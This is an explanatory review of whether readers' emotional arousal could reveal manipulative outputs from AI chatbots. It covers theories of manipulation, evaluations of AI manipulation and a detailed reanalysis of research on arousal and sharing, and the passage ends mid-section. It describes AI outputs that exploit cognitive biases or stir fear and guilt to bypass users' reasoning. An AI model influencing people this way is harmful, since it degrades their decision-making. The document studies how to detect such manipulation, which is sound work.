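# Emotional arousal as a marker of manipulative AI outputs

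## What is emotional arousal, and why might it reveal manipulation?

Emotional arousal is how activated or calm a person is, in body and in feeling. It ranges from sleep through drowsiness and relaxation to alertness and frenzy. High arousal can be pleasant, as for a fan whose team has just scored, or unpleasant, as for a driver who has just skidded on ice. Psychologists have long treated arousal as one of the basic dimensions of emotion, but its connection with artificial intelligence is recent. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now advise people about money, health and politics, and developers want to know whether a model influences users by giving them reasons or by bypassing their reasoning. Influence that bypasses reasoning can be hard to spot in a transcript. Some researchers and designers therefore hope to detect it through readers' reactions, because if manipulative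 text works by stirring people up, their arousal might reveal it.

### Arousal and valence

Emotion researchers usually pair arousal with valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. The best-known map of the two is the circumplex, a circle with valence as its horizontal axis and arousal as its vertical one. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) placed 28 words for feelings on this circle. In the first of several tasks, 36 students sorted the words into eight categories, such as distress and contentment, and then arranged the categories in a ring so that opposites faced each other. Russell used the results to give each word an angle, measured anticlockwise from pure pleasure at 0°, with full arousal at 90°, full displeasure at 180° and sleepiness at 270°.

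The cosine of a word's angle then gives its valence and the sine gives its arousal, each between −1 and 1. "Excited", at 48.6°, has a valence of 0.66 and an arousal of 0.75. "Tense", at 92.8°, has a valence near 0 and an arousal near 1. Two other methods, based on similarity judgements and direct ratings, produced nearly the same layout, and each layout accounted for 94 or 95% of the variance in the others.

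Anger is in the upper left of the circle, where emotions are unpleasant and high in arousal, close to "alarmed" and "afraid". Anxiety was not among the 28 words, but it belongs in the same region because the words closest to it, "tense" and "afraid", are there. Contentment belongs in the lower right, where emotions are pleasant and fairly calm.

Sadness is much more unpleasant than it is low in arousal, though it is usually given as the standard low-arousal emotion. It falls in the lower left, at 207.5°, with a valence of −0.89 and an arousal of only −0.46. When 343 students rated how well such words described their own feelings that day, "sad" was even closer to the horizontal axis, where arousal is neutral.

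Awe's level of arousal is the least certain of the five. Awe too was missing from Russell's list, and the closest word, "astonished", lies at 69.8°, high in arousal and mildly pleasant. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011), a marketing study of news-sharing, also classes awe as a high-arousal emotion, along with anger and anxiety. But National Geographic reports that awe goes with higher vagal tone, a sign of activity in the part of the nervous system that calms the body, so a person may feel stirred by awe while their body calms down.

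Arousal is also different from intensity, since someone can be intensely sad and barely move. Researchers also can't infer arousal from valence. In *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues reviewed six proposals about how the two are related from moment to moment and concluded that the existing evidence was not enough to choose between them. A program that scores a text's negativity therefore does not measure how arousing the text is.

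### Arousal in the text and arousal in the reader

The sentence "Your biopsy result is back, and the doctor would like to see you this afternoon" has almost no expressed arousal, meaning that it doesn't sound agitated or excited. Its predicted arousal is an estimate of how much it will arouse a reader. Someone using a lexicon, a list of words scored by human raters, would combine the scores for "biopsy" and "doctor" with the lower scores of the words around them. A human rater who imagined being the patient would probably guess higher. Evoked arousal is the change that the sentence causes in an actual reader. A patient who has waited a week for the result may feel their heart pound, while a receptionist who types the sentence twenty times a day feels nothing.

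The proposal concerns evoked arousal, but most existing tools analyse only the text. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasive language, takes its arousal scores from a lexicon of word ratings. *RCMN* (2026) sorts public messages by level of arousal and compares the misleading ones with the rest. *ExTax* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that disinformation combines rhetoric with high-arousal emotion, and its detector uses four language models to judge whether a text uses fear, anger, hope, anxiety or sadness. Because that list includes sadness, the detector tracks emotion in general more than arousal. Any of these scores may match what readers feel, but researchers need to test that with readers.

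A reader's arousal can have more than one source. Integral arousal comes from the message. In an earlier version of their study, Berger and Milkman used the phrase "integral affect" for the emotion that an article evokes. Incidental arousal comes from something unrelated, such as climbing stairs, drinking strong coffee or arguing with a colleague. A raised pulse looks much the same in both cases. Evoked arousal is therefore the reader's arousal after the text minus what the same reader's arousal would have been without it. Experimenters can't observe that second quantity, so they approximate it with a measurement taken beforehand or with a second group who read something neutral.

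Incidental arousal complicates measurement, but it is useful in experiments. If half the participants jog on the spot before everyone reads the same message, the wording cannot explain any difference in how the two groups judge it. However, jogging only raises arousal, while a frightening message also gives the reader something to fear. That thought may affect judgment in ways that a pounding heart does not, so results from exercise may not apply to frightening messages.

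### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but it is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Rational persuasion influences people through reasons and evidence they can examine. Coercion restricts people's options until only one sensible course remains.

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, substantially revised March 2026), gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to convince her with reasons. Irving can make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or heighten her fear of something about her plan. Most people would call all of these tactics manipulative. Noggle sorts theories of what they have in common into three rough families.

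On one family of accounts, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages, if they work, but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still deliberates. If it instead means any influence that is not strictly rational, it covers too much, since graphic depictions of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative. A defender can reply that some emotional appeals count as rational, but then has to say which ones, which was the original question. Measuring arousal has the same problem, because it can show that an emotion occurred but not whether the emotion was justified.

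According to trickery theories, a manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation. On this view, a guilt trip makes someone feel more guilt than the facts warrant. According to pressure theories, a manipulator attaches unpleasant consequences to refusal, as in nagging and emotional blackmail. It is easy to see why pressure would raise a person's arousal, but much less clear why a calmly delivered falsehood would.

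Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, stay close to the trickery accounts but make concealment central. They define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware. Playing on a person's emotions therefore counts as manipulation if the person does not see the strategy, while an obvious guilt trip is, strictly, a failed attempt. Noggle objects that guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss and still seem manipulative. Either way, the hidden-influence view partly explains the appeal of bodily signals, because people cannot report an influence they have not noticed, but their heart rate might still respond to it.

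This account also requires intent, which is awkward for software. Noggle's entry sets out several ways to respond. One can drop the requirement, deny that machines manipulate, speak of "manipulation-like" influence, or place the fault in a lack of care, on the part of the system or its designer, about how the influence works. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, sidestep the issue by defining outputs instead of agents. On their definition an output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

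- it is likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences;
- it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
- it does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making.

A rationally persuasive output meets the first condition too, but works by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

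El-Sayed and colleagues also borrow the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between reason-bypassing influence, which operates outside awareness, and reason-countering influence, which triggers emotions or desires that the person consciously feels and that pull against their own judgement. Arousal fits reason-countering influence better. They concede that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming a client's body. A single arousal score for that whole session would combine the persuasion with the manipulation.

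*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which builds on this work at Google DeepMind, defines manipulation most concisely, as bypassing or degrading a person's ability to reason about a decision.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

If manipulation is defined by how it works, it can do harm before it changes what a person believes or does. El-Sayed and colleagues call this process harm, meaning damage to a person's autonomy or to the integrity of their thinking, whatever they end up doing. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the new belief or behaviour. On this account, manipulation does process harm even if the target ends up better off. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm, as when an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and the person goes on to develop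 an eating disorder.

Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues, which are tactics visible in the text, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they talk to the model. Developers can measure propensity before they release a model because they can observe what it writes. If propensity reliably predicted efficacy, they could also estimate the model's impact before anyone was harmed.

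An arousal signal would fall between the two, because it requires a reader but does not require the reader to change their mind. Its supporters want to use it as evidence about the process, but this works only if arousal shows that something has happened to the person's reasoning, which is not true by definition. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, so anyone who says that a technology causes a loss of autonomy has to test the claim. Claims that a technology causes a loss of reasoning need testing too.

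### The proposal as a chain

Spelled out, the hope that arousal could reveal manipulation rests on three claims:

1. Manipulative outputs raise the reader's arousal.
2. Raised arousal weakens the reader's reasoning.
3. Weakened reasoning changes what the reader believes or does.

The first claim is the one that would make arousal a marker of manipulation, while the second and third explain why arousal might matter. Arousal could mark manipulation even if those two were false, just as fever helps a doctor detect an infection whether or not the fever itself does any damage. But the link has to be both strong, meaning that most manipulative outputs raise arousal, and specific, meaning that other outputs seldom do. Suppose that 80% of manipulative outputs arouse readers, and so do 80% of honest ones. The link is strong, but a high arousal reading doesn't help an evaluator tell the two apart.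 If only 10% of honest outputs arouse readers, a high reading is evidence of manipulation, because it is eight times as likely after a manipulative output as after an honest one.

The chain has another weakness as a causal account, because effects shrink along it. In the simplest case, where every relation is linear and each step acts only on the next, the standardised effects multiply. Three links of 0.3 each, a respectable size in psychology, would give an overall effect of 0.027. Evidence for one link is therefore poor evidence for the whole chain. An output can also influence someone without going through all the middle steps. An invented statistic can change a belief without raising arousal, and a fright can make someone act promptly and sensibly on a true warning.

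### Why the evidence is so often about sharing

Much of the research that people cite as evidence that arousal is powerful measured how often people shared messages, not how they reasoned or what they believed.

The theoretical reason comes from Berger and Milkman, who describe arousal as "a state of mobilization". Sharing an article takes action, so they argued that people should share content more when it activates them. On this account, anger should increase sharing and sadness should not, a difference that valence alone would not predict because both emotions are unpleasant.

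Sharing was also convenient to measure. Websites routinely log it, and the *New York Times* continually published a list of its most e-mailed articles, so researchers had an outcome for thousands of texts without recruiting readers. Measuring persuasion requires asking people about their beliefs and comparing their answers with a baseline. Misinformation research later adopted the idea that arousal affects sharing. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues, 2025) still introduces anger as a high-arousal emotion and sadness as a low-arousal one when explaining what spreads on social media. It also loosely equates arousal with how much emotion a text carries, a common imprecision in this literature.

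But people can share a message without being persuaded by it. Berger and Milkman note that people also share to be useful, to look knowledgeable, to make sense of an experience or to feel closer to someone. Some share things to mock them. Chuai and colleagues cite earlier work in which users passed on posts to signal their political loyalties even when they knew the content was inaccurate. Persuasion without sharing matters more for chatbots, because someone can change their vote or their pension plan after a private conversation and forward nothing. Share counts are evidence about whether arousal leads to action, which is not one of the three claims. To support the second or third claim, a study would also have to record how well the sharers reasoned or what they came to believe.

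## What did the first studies of arousal and sharing find?

The claim that arousal makes people share things comes mainly from two papers by Jonah Berger, a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania. The first, written with Katherine Milkman, combined a study of *New York Times* articles with three small experiments. In the second, Berger raised people's arousal with film clips or a minute of jogging and then gave them something unrelated that they could share.

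### Which articles did readers e-mail?

Berger and Milkman used a program that visited the newspaper's home page every 15 minutes from 30 August to 30 November 2008. It collected 6,956 articles, excluding blogs and agency stories, and recorded where each one appeared on the page and for how long. The newspaper's most-e-mailed list showed the top 25 articles of the past 24 hours, and 20% of the sampled articles reached it.

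A word-counting program then scored every article for positivity (the percentage of positive words minus the percentage of negative ones) and emotionality (the sum of the two percentages). No such program was available for particular emotions, so people rated a random sample of 2,566 articles for awe, anger, anxiety, sadness, usefulness, interest and surprise. A separate group of three raters, who did not know the hypotheses, scored each quality from 1 to 5. "What Red Ink? Wall Street Paid Hefty Bonuses" scored high on anger, and "For Stocks, Worst Single-Day Drop in Two Decades" scored high on anxiety. These are ordinary news stories, and the study did not compare honest messages with manipulative ones.

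The other 4,390 articles had no ratings. Berger and Milkman gave each one the average score on every quality and added a variable to the analysis that marked it as unrated. When they dropped these articles, the results barely changed.

They analysed the data with logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of an article changes its odds of making the list. If p is the probability of making the list, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The model has this form:

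ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁ × emotionality + β₂ × positivity + β₃ × awe + β₄ × anger + β₅ × anxiety + β₆ × sadness + controls

The constant α varies by day to account for that day's news. Berger and Milkman standardised the scores, so each β is the change in the log of the odds when an article scores one standard deviation higher on that quality and the same on all the others. Their main model, the fourth of six, also controlled for the article's length, its author's fame and the hours it spent in each part of the home page. The table gives this model's coefficients. The odds ratio, exp(β), is the factor by which the odds change, and the last column applies it to an article that starts with a 20% chance.

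| Quality (one standard deviation higher) | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Chance of making the list, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.38 | 1.46 | 26.8% |
| Awe | 0.34 | 1.40 | 26.0% |
| Practical usefulness | 0.34 | 1.40 | 26.0% |
| Interest | 0.29 | 1.34 | 25.0% |
| Anxiety | 0.24 | 1.27 | 24.1% |
| Emotionality | 0.22 | 1.25 | 23.8% |
| Positivity | 0.16 | 1.17 | 22.7% |
| Surprise | 0.16 | 1.17 | 22.7% |
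| Sadness | −0.17 | 0.84 | 17.4% |

Anger and anxiety went with more e-mailing and sadness with less, as the arousal account predicted and valence alone would not.

Usefulness predicted sharing as strongly as awe did, and interest predicted it more strongly than anxiety. One of the articles that raters found most useful was called "Voter Resources", which probably aroused few readers. Heavy sharing is therefore a poor sign that an article aroused its readers.

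The four emotions also explained fairly little of which articles made the list. McFadden's R², a measure of how well a logistic model fits, was 0.04 with positivity and emotionality alone and 0.07 with the four emotions added. Adding the other qualities and the controls, such as home-page position, raised it to 0.28. When Berger and Milkman compared articles only within the same section of the newspaper, the sadness coefficient shrank to −0.12 and was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the coefficients for anger, awe and anxiety were.

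The outcome is also limited, since an article can make the list either because a large share of its readers sent it on or because many people opened it. An infuriating headline might lead to either. The hours an article spent on the home page control for its visibility but don't show how many people clicked on it.

### Odds and probabilities

Berger and Milkman's best-known number is that a one-standard-deviation rise in anger increases an article's odds of making the list by 34%. The number is right, but it isn't a change in odds. Starting from a 20% chance:

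1. The odds are 0.25.
2. The anger coefficient is 0.38, and exp(0.38) is 1.46, so the new odds are 0.25 × 1.46 = 0.366.
3. Converted back, the probability is 0.366 / 1.366 = 0.268, or about 27%.
4. The odds have risen by 46%. The probability has risen from 20% to about 27%, which is a relative rise of 34%, or 7 percentage points.

The 34% is thus a relative change in probability. Berger and Milkman correctly label it as a change in "fitted probability" in their chart, but call it a change in odds in the text. The chart mistakenly gives the drop for sadness as 16%, which matches the fall in the odds (exp(−0.17) is 0.84). From a 20% base, the probability falls by only about 13%.

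Odds and probabilities are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal when an outcome is rare. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, put the limit at an incidence of about 10%. In their example of a drug trial, 85% of treated patients survive, against 70% of those on a placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but treated patients are only 1.2 times as likely to survive. Making the most-e-mailed list, at 20%, is common enough for the difference between the two ratios to matter, though the difference is much smaller than in the drug example.

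Berger and Milkman also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in anger had the same effect on sharing as 2.9 extra hours as the lead story, which they describe as nearly four times the average time articles spend there. That average includes the 72% of articles that never led the page. Those that did lead stayed there for 2.6 hours on average, so the comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, but the effect is still sizeable for a quality of the writing or the subject.

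### Raters' guesses about readers' emotions

In the newspaper study, Berger and Milkman inferred arousal from the emotion category instead of measuring it. Raters judged how angry an article would make "most readers" feel, so their scores were predictions of readers' anger. The raters agreed well with one another, which makes the anger scores more reliable but doesn't show whether angry articles increased readers' arousal.

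The inference is weakest for awe. The rating instructions described it partly as "an experience of wow that makes you stop and think", which doesn't sound much like a push to act. Awe can also calm the body, as mentioned earlier, although *A closer look at the time course of bodily responses* (Takano and Nomura, 2023) reviews other studies in which it came with goose bumps or more sweat-gland activity. In the paper's own experiment, 77 Japanese students watched two-minute nature videos while sensors recorded small jumps in the skin's electrical conductance, a sign of activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action. The students averaged 2.4 jumps during awe-inspiring videos, 1.7 during amusing ones and 0.9 during neutral ones, but their pupils were widest during the amusing videos. Awe may well be arousing in some cases, such as when people watch a film of a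 starry sky, and calming in others. If so, its coefficient can't count as clear support for the arousal account.

Sadness was the only low-arousal emotion that raters scored, so half of the predicted pattern, that low-arousal emotions go with less sharing, depends on it. Raters also tended to give sad articles higher scores for anger and anxiety (the correlations were 0.42 and 0.45). The negative coefficient for sadness therefore describes an article that is sadder than others but no angrier or more worrying, whereas much sad news also provokes anger or worry. The case for arousal would have been stronger if raters had also scored contentment, which is calm but pleasant, and it had gone with less e-mailing.

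*Do Facial Expressions Predict Ad Sharing?* (2019) examined the facial expressions of thousands of viewers across hundreds of advertisements. Smiles and wrinkled noses, a sign of disgust, went with more sharing, while furrowed brows and downturned mouths went with less. Again, valence alone can't explain the pattern. Watching people's faces gets closer to what they feel, but it is often unclear how arousing a given emotion is, so the study's interpretation in terms of arousal is tentative. The disgust result also complicates any simple rule, since Berger and Milkman found no link between disgust and e-mailing. They suggest that *New York Times* articles rarely disgust anyone.

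### Stories rewritten to amuse, anger or sadden

An observational study can't show that emotion caused the e-mailing, so Berger and Milkman ran three experiments. In each, participants read one of two versions of a story, assigned at random, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to share it. They also rated their arousal on three seven-point scales: passive to active, mellow to fired up, and low to high energy.

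In the amusement story, the pork sausage brand Jimmy Dean hires a new spokesperson, who is a farmer in the plain version and a rabbi in the funny one. In the anger story, United Airlines baggage handlers damage a band's guitars. They dent the guitars in the milder version, and the airline offers to help pay, while in the harsher version they smash them and seem not to care, and the airline refuses to help. The sadness story is about a woman relearning how to grip after she was injured, either in the September 11 attacks or in a fall down the stairs at her office.

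| Emotion | Participants | Willingness to share, stronger vs weaker version | Arousal, stronger vs weaker version | Mediation test (Sobel z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 49 | 3.97 vs 2.92 | 3.73 vs 2.92 | 2.02 |
| Anger | 45 | 5.71 vs 3.37 | 4.48 vs 3.00 | 1.95 |
| Sadness | 47 | 2.39 vs 3.80 | 2.75 vs 3.89 | −2.32 |

All the differences in sharing and arousal were statistically significant and in the direction Berger and Milkman had predicted. (The sadness tests have 46 degrees of freedom, which would need 48 participants, so either that figure or the reported sample size is probably a slip.) The sadness result is the most informative of the three because people were less willing to share the sadder version, when they should have been more willing if strong emotion simply made a story more compelling.

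The last column gives the Sobel z from a mediation test, which estimates how much of the story version's effect on willingness to share occurs through arousal. Let a be the effect of the story version on arousal, and b the link between arousal and willingness to share when the version is held constant. The product ab is the part of the effect that occurs through arousal, and the Sobel z is ab divided by its standard error. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. All three values are close to that threshold, and the one for anger falls just short.

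In the anger comparison, readers of the harsher story were 1.48 points higher in arousal, and each additional point of arousal went with 0.65 points more willingness to share. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.96 points, about 41% of the 2.34-point gap in willingness to share between the two versions. That estimate is probably too high, because the 0.65 appears to come from an analysis that did not hold the version constant. But three quick self-ratings are a noisy measure of arousal, and noise would make its role look smaller than it is. Still, much of the angrier story's effect may have had nothing to do with arousal.

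Something other than arousal might explain these results. Readers who learn that an airline smashes guitars and won't pay have a more useful warning to pass on, and a better reason to want the company punished, than readers of the other version. Indignant readers might then report both more energy and more interest in sharing, even if the energy didn't make them want to share. Berger and Milkman had checked beforehand that the two versions did not differ in interest, positivity or other emotions, which rules out some alternative explanations but not the useful warning or the wish to punish. People may also hesitate to send friends the sad story about September 11 because they don't want to upset them. Berger and Milkman suggest that people share positive stories partly to lift others' moods.

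Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, explain that a mediation test can't prove what caused an effect, because any unmeasured variable that rises and falls with the measured one could be the real cause. Berger and Milkman assigned stories at random, but they could not randomly assign arousal. Hauser and colleagues add that asking people about their feelings can change those feelings or what people do next. Berger and Milkman describe the sharing question before the arousal scales. If participants answered in that order, rating their arousal could not have changed their answer about sharing, but saying they were eager to share might have led them to report feeling more "fired up".

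These participants only said what they would do, but that is less of a problem when the aim is to rank messages. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, compared the answers of 993 survey participants with the number of times Twitter users had shared the same political headlines, and found a correlation of 0.44. Because they compared headlines rather than individuals, their result doesn't show whether the people who said they would share something went on to do it. They also warn that an experimental treatment might change what people say they will share without changing what they do share. That warning applies to these three experiments, which measured how treatments changed what people said they would do.

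The experiments were also small. In standard deviations, the differences in willingness to share were about 0.96 for amusement, 1.30 for anger and 0.97 for sadness, which are very large effects for changing a few details of a story. With 45 people in two groups, a difference must be at least about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true effect were 0.3, any significant result in the right direction would therefore be at least twice as large as the truth. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls this the "winner's curse". The effects may still be real, since three experiments in a row found them, but their size is hard to take at face value.

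### Arousal from film clips and jogging

In *Arousal increases social transmission of information*, Berger (2011) used incidental arousal, which comes from something unrelated to the story, to separate the effect of arousal from the effect of the story's content.

In the first of two experiments, 93 students watched film clips chosen to make them feel amused, anxious, content, sad or neutral. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do We Share Stories, News, and Information With Others?*, they then began what they believed was a separate study, in which they saw an emotionally neutral article and video and rated how willing they would be to share them. Students who had watched a clip meant to make them amused or anxious were more willing to share than those whose clip was meant to make them content or sad.

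This design includes contentment, which the newspaper study left out, and high- and low-arousal emotions differed in the direction Berger predicted. But film clips do more than change arousal. An anxious viewer may want company or reassurance, and someone who has just laughed may want to keep the fun going with friends. Either desire could make people keener to share. The study again measured intention to share, not actual sharing, and had only about 19 students for each of the five kinds of clip.

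The second experiment used jogging to raise arousal with little emotional content. Forty students either sat still or jogged lightly on the spot for 60 seconds, then read a neutral online news article that they could e-mail to anyone. According to Pacific Standard's *Raise That Pulse, Share That Link*, 75% of those who had jogged e-mailed the article, compared with 33% of those who had sat still. This was the only one of the five experiments to measure sharing itself rather than willingness to share.

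The result is easy to misreport, for much the same reason as the anger figure. The Journalist's Resource, in a summary also titled *Arousal increases social transmission of information*, reported that joggers were "42% more likely" to e-mail the article, but the gap was 42 percentage points. Joggers were more than twice as likely to send it, and their odds of sending it were about six times as high.

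That is an enormous effect for a minute of light exercise, but the estimate is very imprecise. Assuming two groups of about 20, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 14 to 70 percentage points, so the true effect could be modest or huge. A significant result from so few people is also likely to be an overestimate. It is unclear how much of the gap came from exercise increasing sharing and how much, if any, came from sitting still reducing it. Being told to sit still for a minute might have made some students bored or sleepy. A third group who went straight to the article would have helped to separate the two effects.

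If the jogging effect is real, it would be the best evidence in either paper that arousal itself increases sharing, since jogging gave nobody a new reason to send the article. But *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?* (2024) reports two attempts to reproduce it, and neither found an effect of jogging on students' willingness to share news on social media.

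## Has the link between arousal and sharing been replicated?

The link has been only partly replicated. Two larger studies failed to reproduce the effect of jogging on sharing, but studies of real articles and posts have given the link more support. People often share sad content less than some kinds of high-arousal content, as *New York Times* readers did. However, the emotions linked to the most sharing vary between studies, and the results for anger conflict.

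### Repeating the jogging experiment

In *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?*, Prowten and colleagues repeated Berger's experiment twice and found no effect of arousal either time. Their studies had 111 and 160 undergraduates, while Berger's had 40. Prowten and colleagues raised arousal in the same way as Berger but measured sharing differently. Berger gave students an article they could e-mail and counted how many sent it, while Prowten and colleagues asked students how willing they were to share news articles on social media.

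Both studies were big enough to detect an effect as large as Berger's. The gap he reported, 75% against 33%, is equivalent to roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Assuming two equal groups, even the smaller study had a better than 99% chance of detecting that. The studies were less able to detect small effects. If jogging increased willingness to share by 0.3 standard deviations, the study with 111 students would have had about a 35% chance of detecting it and the study with 160 about a 48% chance, so there would have been about a one in three chance that both missed it. Jogging may still have a small effect, but a large one now looks unlikely, at least for sharing on social media.

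The change of outcome from e-mailing to posting leaves some room for doubt. Someone who e-mails an article picks a recipient, whereas someone who posts it has to consider how it will look to everyone they know. Arousal might prompt a person to send a quick e-mail without changing their view of what is worth posting. It might also affect what people do more than what they say they would do. But Berger proposed that activation of the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and sweating, boosts "social transmission" in general, which should include posting. A large repeat of the experiment with e-mail would settle the question.

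Prowten and colleagues limit their conclusion to incidental arousal, which comes from something other than the message. If jogging had increased sharing, bodily arousal could have explained why people share infuriating news. That explanation has now lost its main support, but the result doesn't change the observation that *New York Times* readers e-mailed infuriating articles. Integral arousal, which comes from the message itself, might also work differently, because people have reason to connect it with the news. Someone who has just jogged knows why their heart is pounding and has no reason to make that connection. To find out whether this difference matters, researchers have to vary or measure how arousing the content is.

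### Choosing which stories to pass on

*Individual choose-to-transmit decisions* (2018) reports six online studies in which US residents decided whether to share short stories. In Studies 1a and 1b, they more often chose positive, low-arousal stories than negative, high-arousal ones about threats and social interactions.

The stories differed in valence as well as arousal, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the arousal account. If people prefer to pass on pleasant things, as Berger and Milkman also found, that preference could have outweighed a real effect of arousal. The result shows that arousal was not the strongest influence on these choices, but not whether it had any influence. A better test would compare stories that are equally unpleasant but differ in how agitating they are.

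Studies 2A and 2B varied the audience instead. Participants were more willing to tell friends than strangers or disliked acquaintances about stories that triggered disgust, fear, anger or sadness. A story is presumably just as arousing whoever hears it next, so differences in arousal can't explain this pattern. None of the major theories of social transmission fit the six studies well as a whole. The idea that people tell emotional stories to win support from others, for example, fit some of the studies but not others.

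### Retelling stories from memory

Other researchers study transmission with a version of the telephone game. One person reads a story and writes it down from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and the researchers count how many of the original details remain.

Unusually, one such experiment measured bodily arousal directly. Thirty-six people, in 12 chains of three, read eight short stories while electrodes on their palms recorded skin conductance, which rises with sweating. In one story, a man adds urine to his breakfast smoothie for its supposed health benefits, and in another version he adds it to his children's smoothies. The stories that produced larger skin responses lost more details as they were passed along, and the researchers concluded that arousal made transmission less faithful.

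Their data are too noisy to support that conclusion. The estimated effect was −0.70 with a standard error of 0.66, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval of −2.0 to 0.6, so arousal might have made the retellings worse, slightly better or no different. When the researchers used a second person's coding of the retellings, the estimate shrank to −0.24, with a standard error of 0.50. In a companion experiment without electrodes, 40 people retold angry stories more faithfully than happy or grateful ones, which fits the arousal account, but that difference did not reappear among the 36 who wore electrodes.

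Unlike sharing a link, retelling a story also depends on memory. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compared the two using the same stories. Each of three stories had a neutral version and a version with one detail changed to make it negative, threatening or disgusting. In the disgusting version of a story about a hospital outbreak, for instance, the likely source was contaminated faeces in the toilets, while in the neutral version the disease spread by touch. In the first experiment, 1,080 people in Britain retold the stories in chains of three. In the second, another 1,200 said whether they would share them, either anonymously on a large site such as Reddit or with friends on their favourite social network.

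| Detail added | Retelling | Willingness to share anonymously | Willingness to share with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | More details survived | Higher | Higher |
| Threatening | More details survived | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Disgusting | No clear difference | Lower | No clear difference |

The negative detail multiplied the odds of sharing by about 1.9 when sharing was anonymous and 1.8 when it was among friends. Threat and disgust are more relevant to arousal, since both are supposed to put the body on alert, and neither made people more likely to share. However, Acerbi did not measure arousal and used only one story for each kind of detail, so an oddity in a single story could explain a result. For example, even the neutral version of the outbreak story warns readers about an infectious disease.

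People remembered and retold the threatening story better but were not clearly more willing to share it, which suggests that the type of transmission matters. If arousal helps people remember a story, it could affect gossip and urban legends, which people retell from memory, but do little for posts that anyone can share with one tap. Acerbi suggests that online sharing may, surprisingly, depend less on such features than word of mouth does.

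### Clicking on headlines

Field experiments on headlines avoid the main weakness of the *New York Times* data, that emotional articles differ from other articles in many ways. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, warn that topic, timing and the author's following can all distort such comparisons. They cite a Twitter study in which the author's characteristics and past success accounted for essentially all of the best model's ability to predict a tweet's popularity.

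The website Upworthy, a pioneer of clickbait, avoided this problem by testing several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these trials, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They counted emotional words with fixed dictionaries and registered their predictions before they received the data for the main analysis.

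Robertson and colleagues' results for specific emotions are almost the opposite of what the arousal account would suggest. When the proportion of sadness words rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a click rose by 0.7%. The same rise lowered the odds by 0.7% for fear words and by 0.9% for joy words. Anger words had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had expected anger and fear to increase clicks along with sadness.

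All these effects are tiny. Negative words in general had a clearer effect, but one extra negative word in a headline of average length still raised the click rate by only 2.3% in relative terms, which would take the average rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. Upworthy's editors could still benefit from this because they had hundreds of millions of page views, but nobody could use it to predict what a particular reader would do.

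Clicking also differs from sharing. Robertson and colleagues point out that people click in private but share in front of others, so concerns about reputation and group loyalty affect sharing more. A person might read sad stories without posting any of them. The dictionaries measured the emotion expressed in the headline, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about what readers felt.

The Upworthy clicks help show how far the *New York Times* most-e-mailed list reflects clicks rather than readers' decisions to send articles on, a question the newspaper study left open. If newspaper readers respond to headlines as Upworthy's visitors did, sad articles did not miss the list for lack of clicks, and angry ones did not reach it just because their headlines attracted clicks. This makes it more likely that emotion affected the decision to send an article on, as Berger and Milkman believed.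 The comparison is loose, however, because Upworthy varied the wording of headlines while the newspaper's articles differed in subject.

### Sharing tweets and articles

The closest replication of the *New York Times* study is *Emotions and virality* (Pivecka, Ratzinger and Florack, 2022), which examined tweets by the leaders of Austria's five parliamentary parties. The researchers recruited 188 people at an Austrian university to rate how strongly each tweet was meant to evoke each of eight emotions. They then labelled each of the 3,214 rated tweets with its highest-scoring emotion and classed that emotion as high or low in arousal according to Russell's circumplex.

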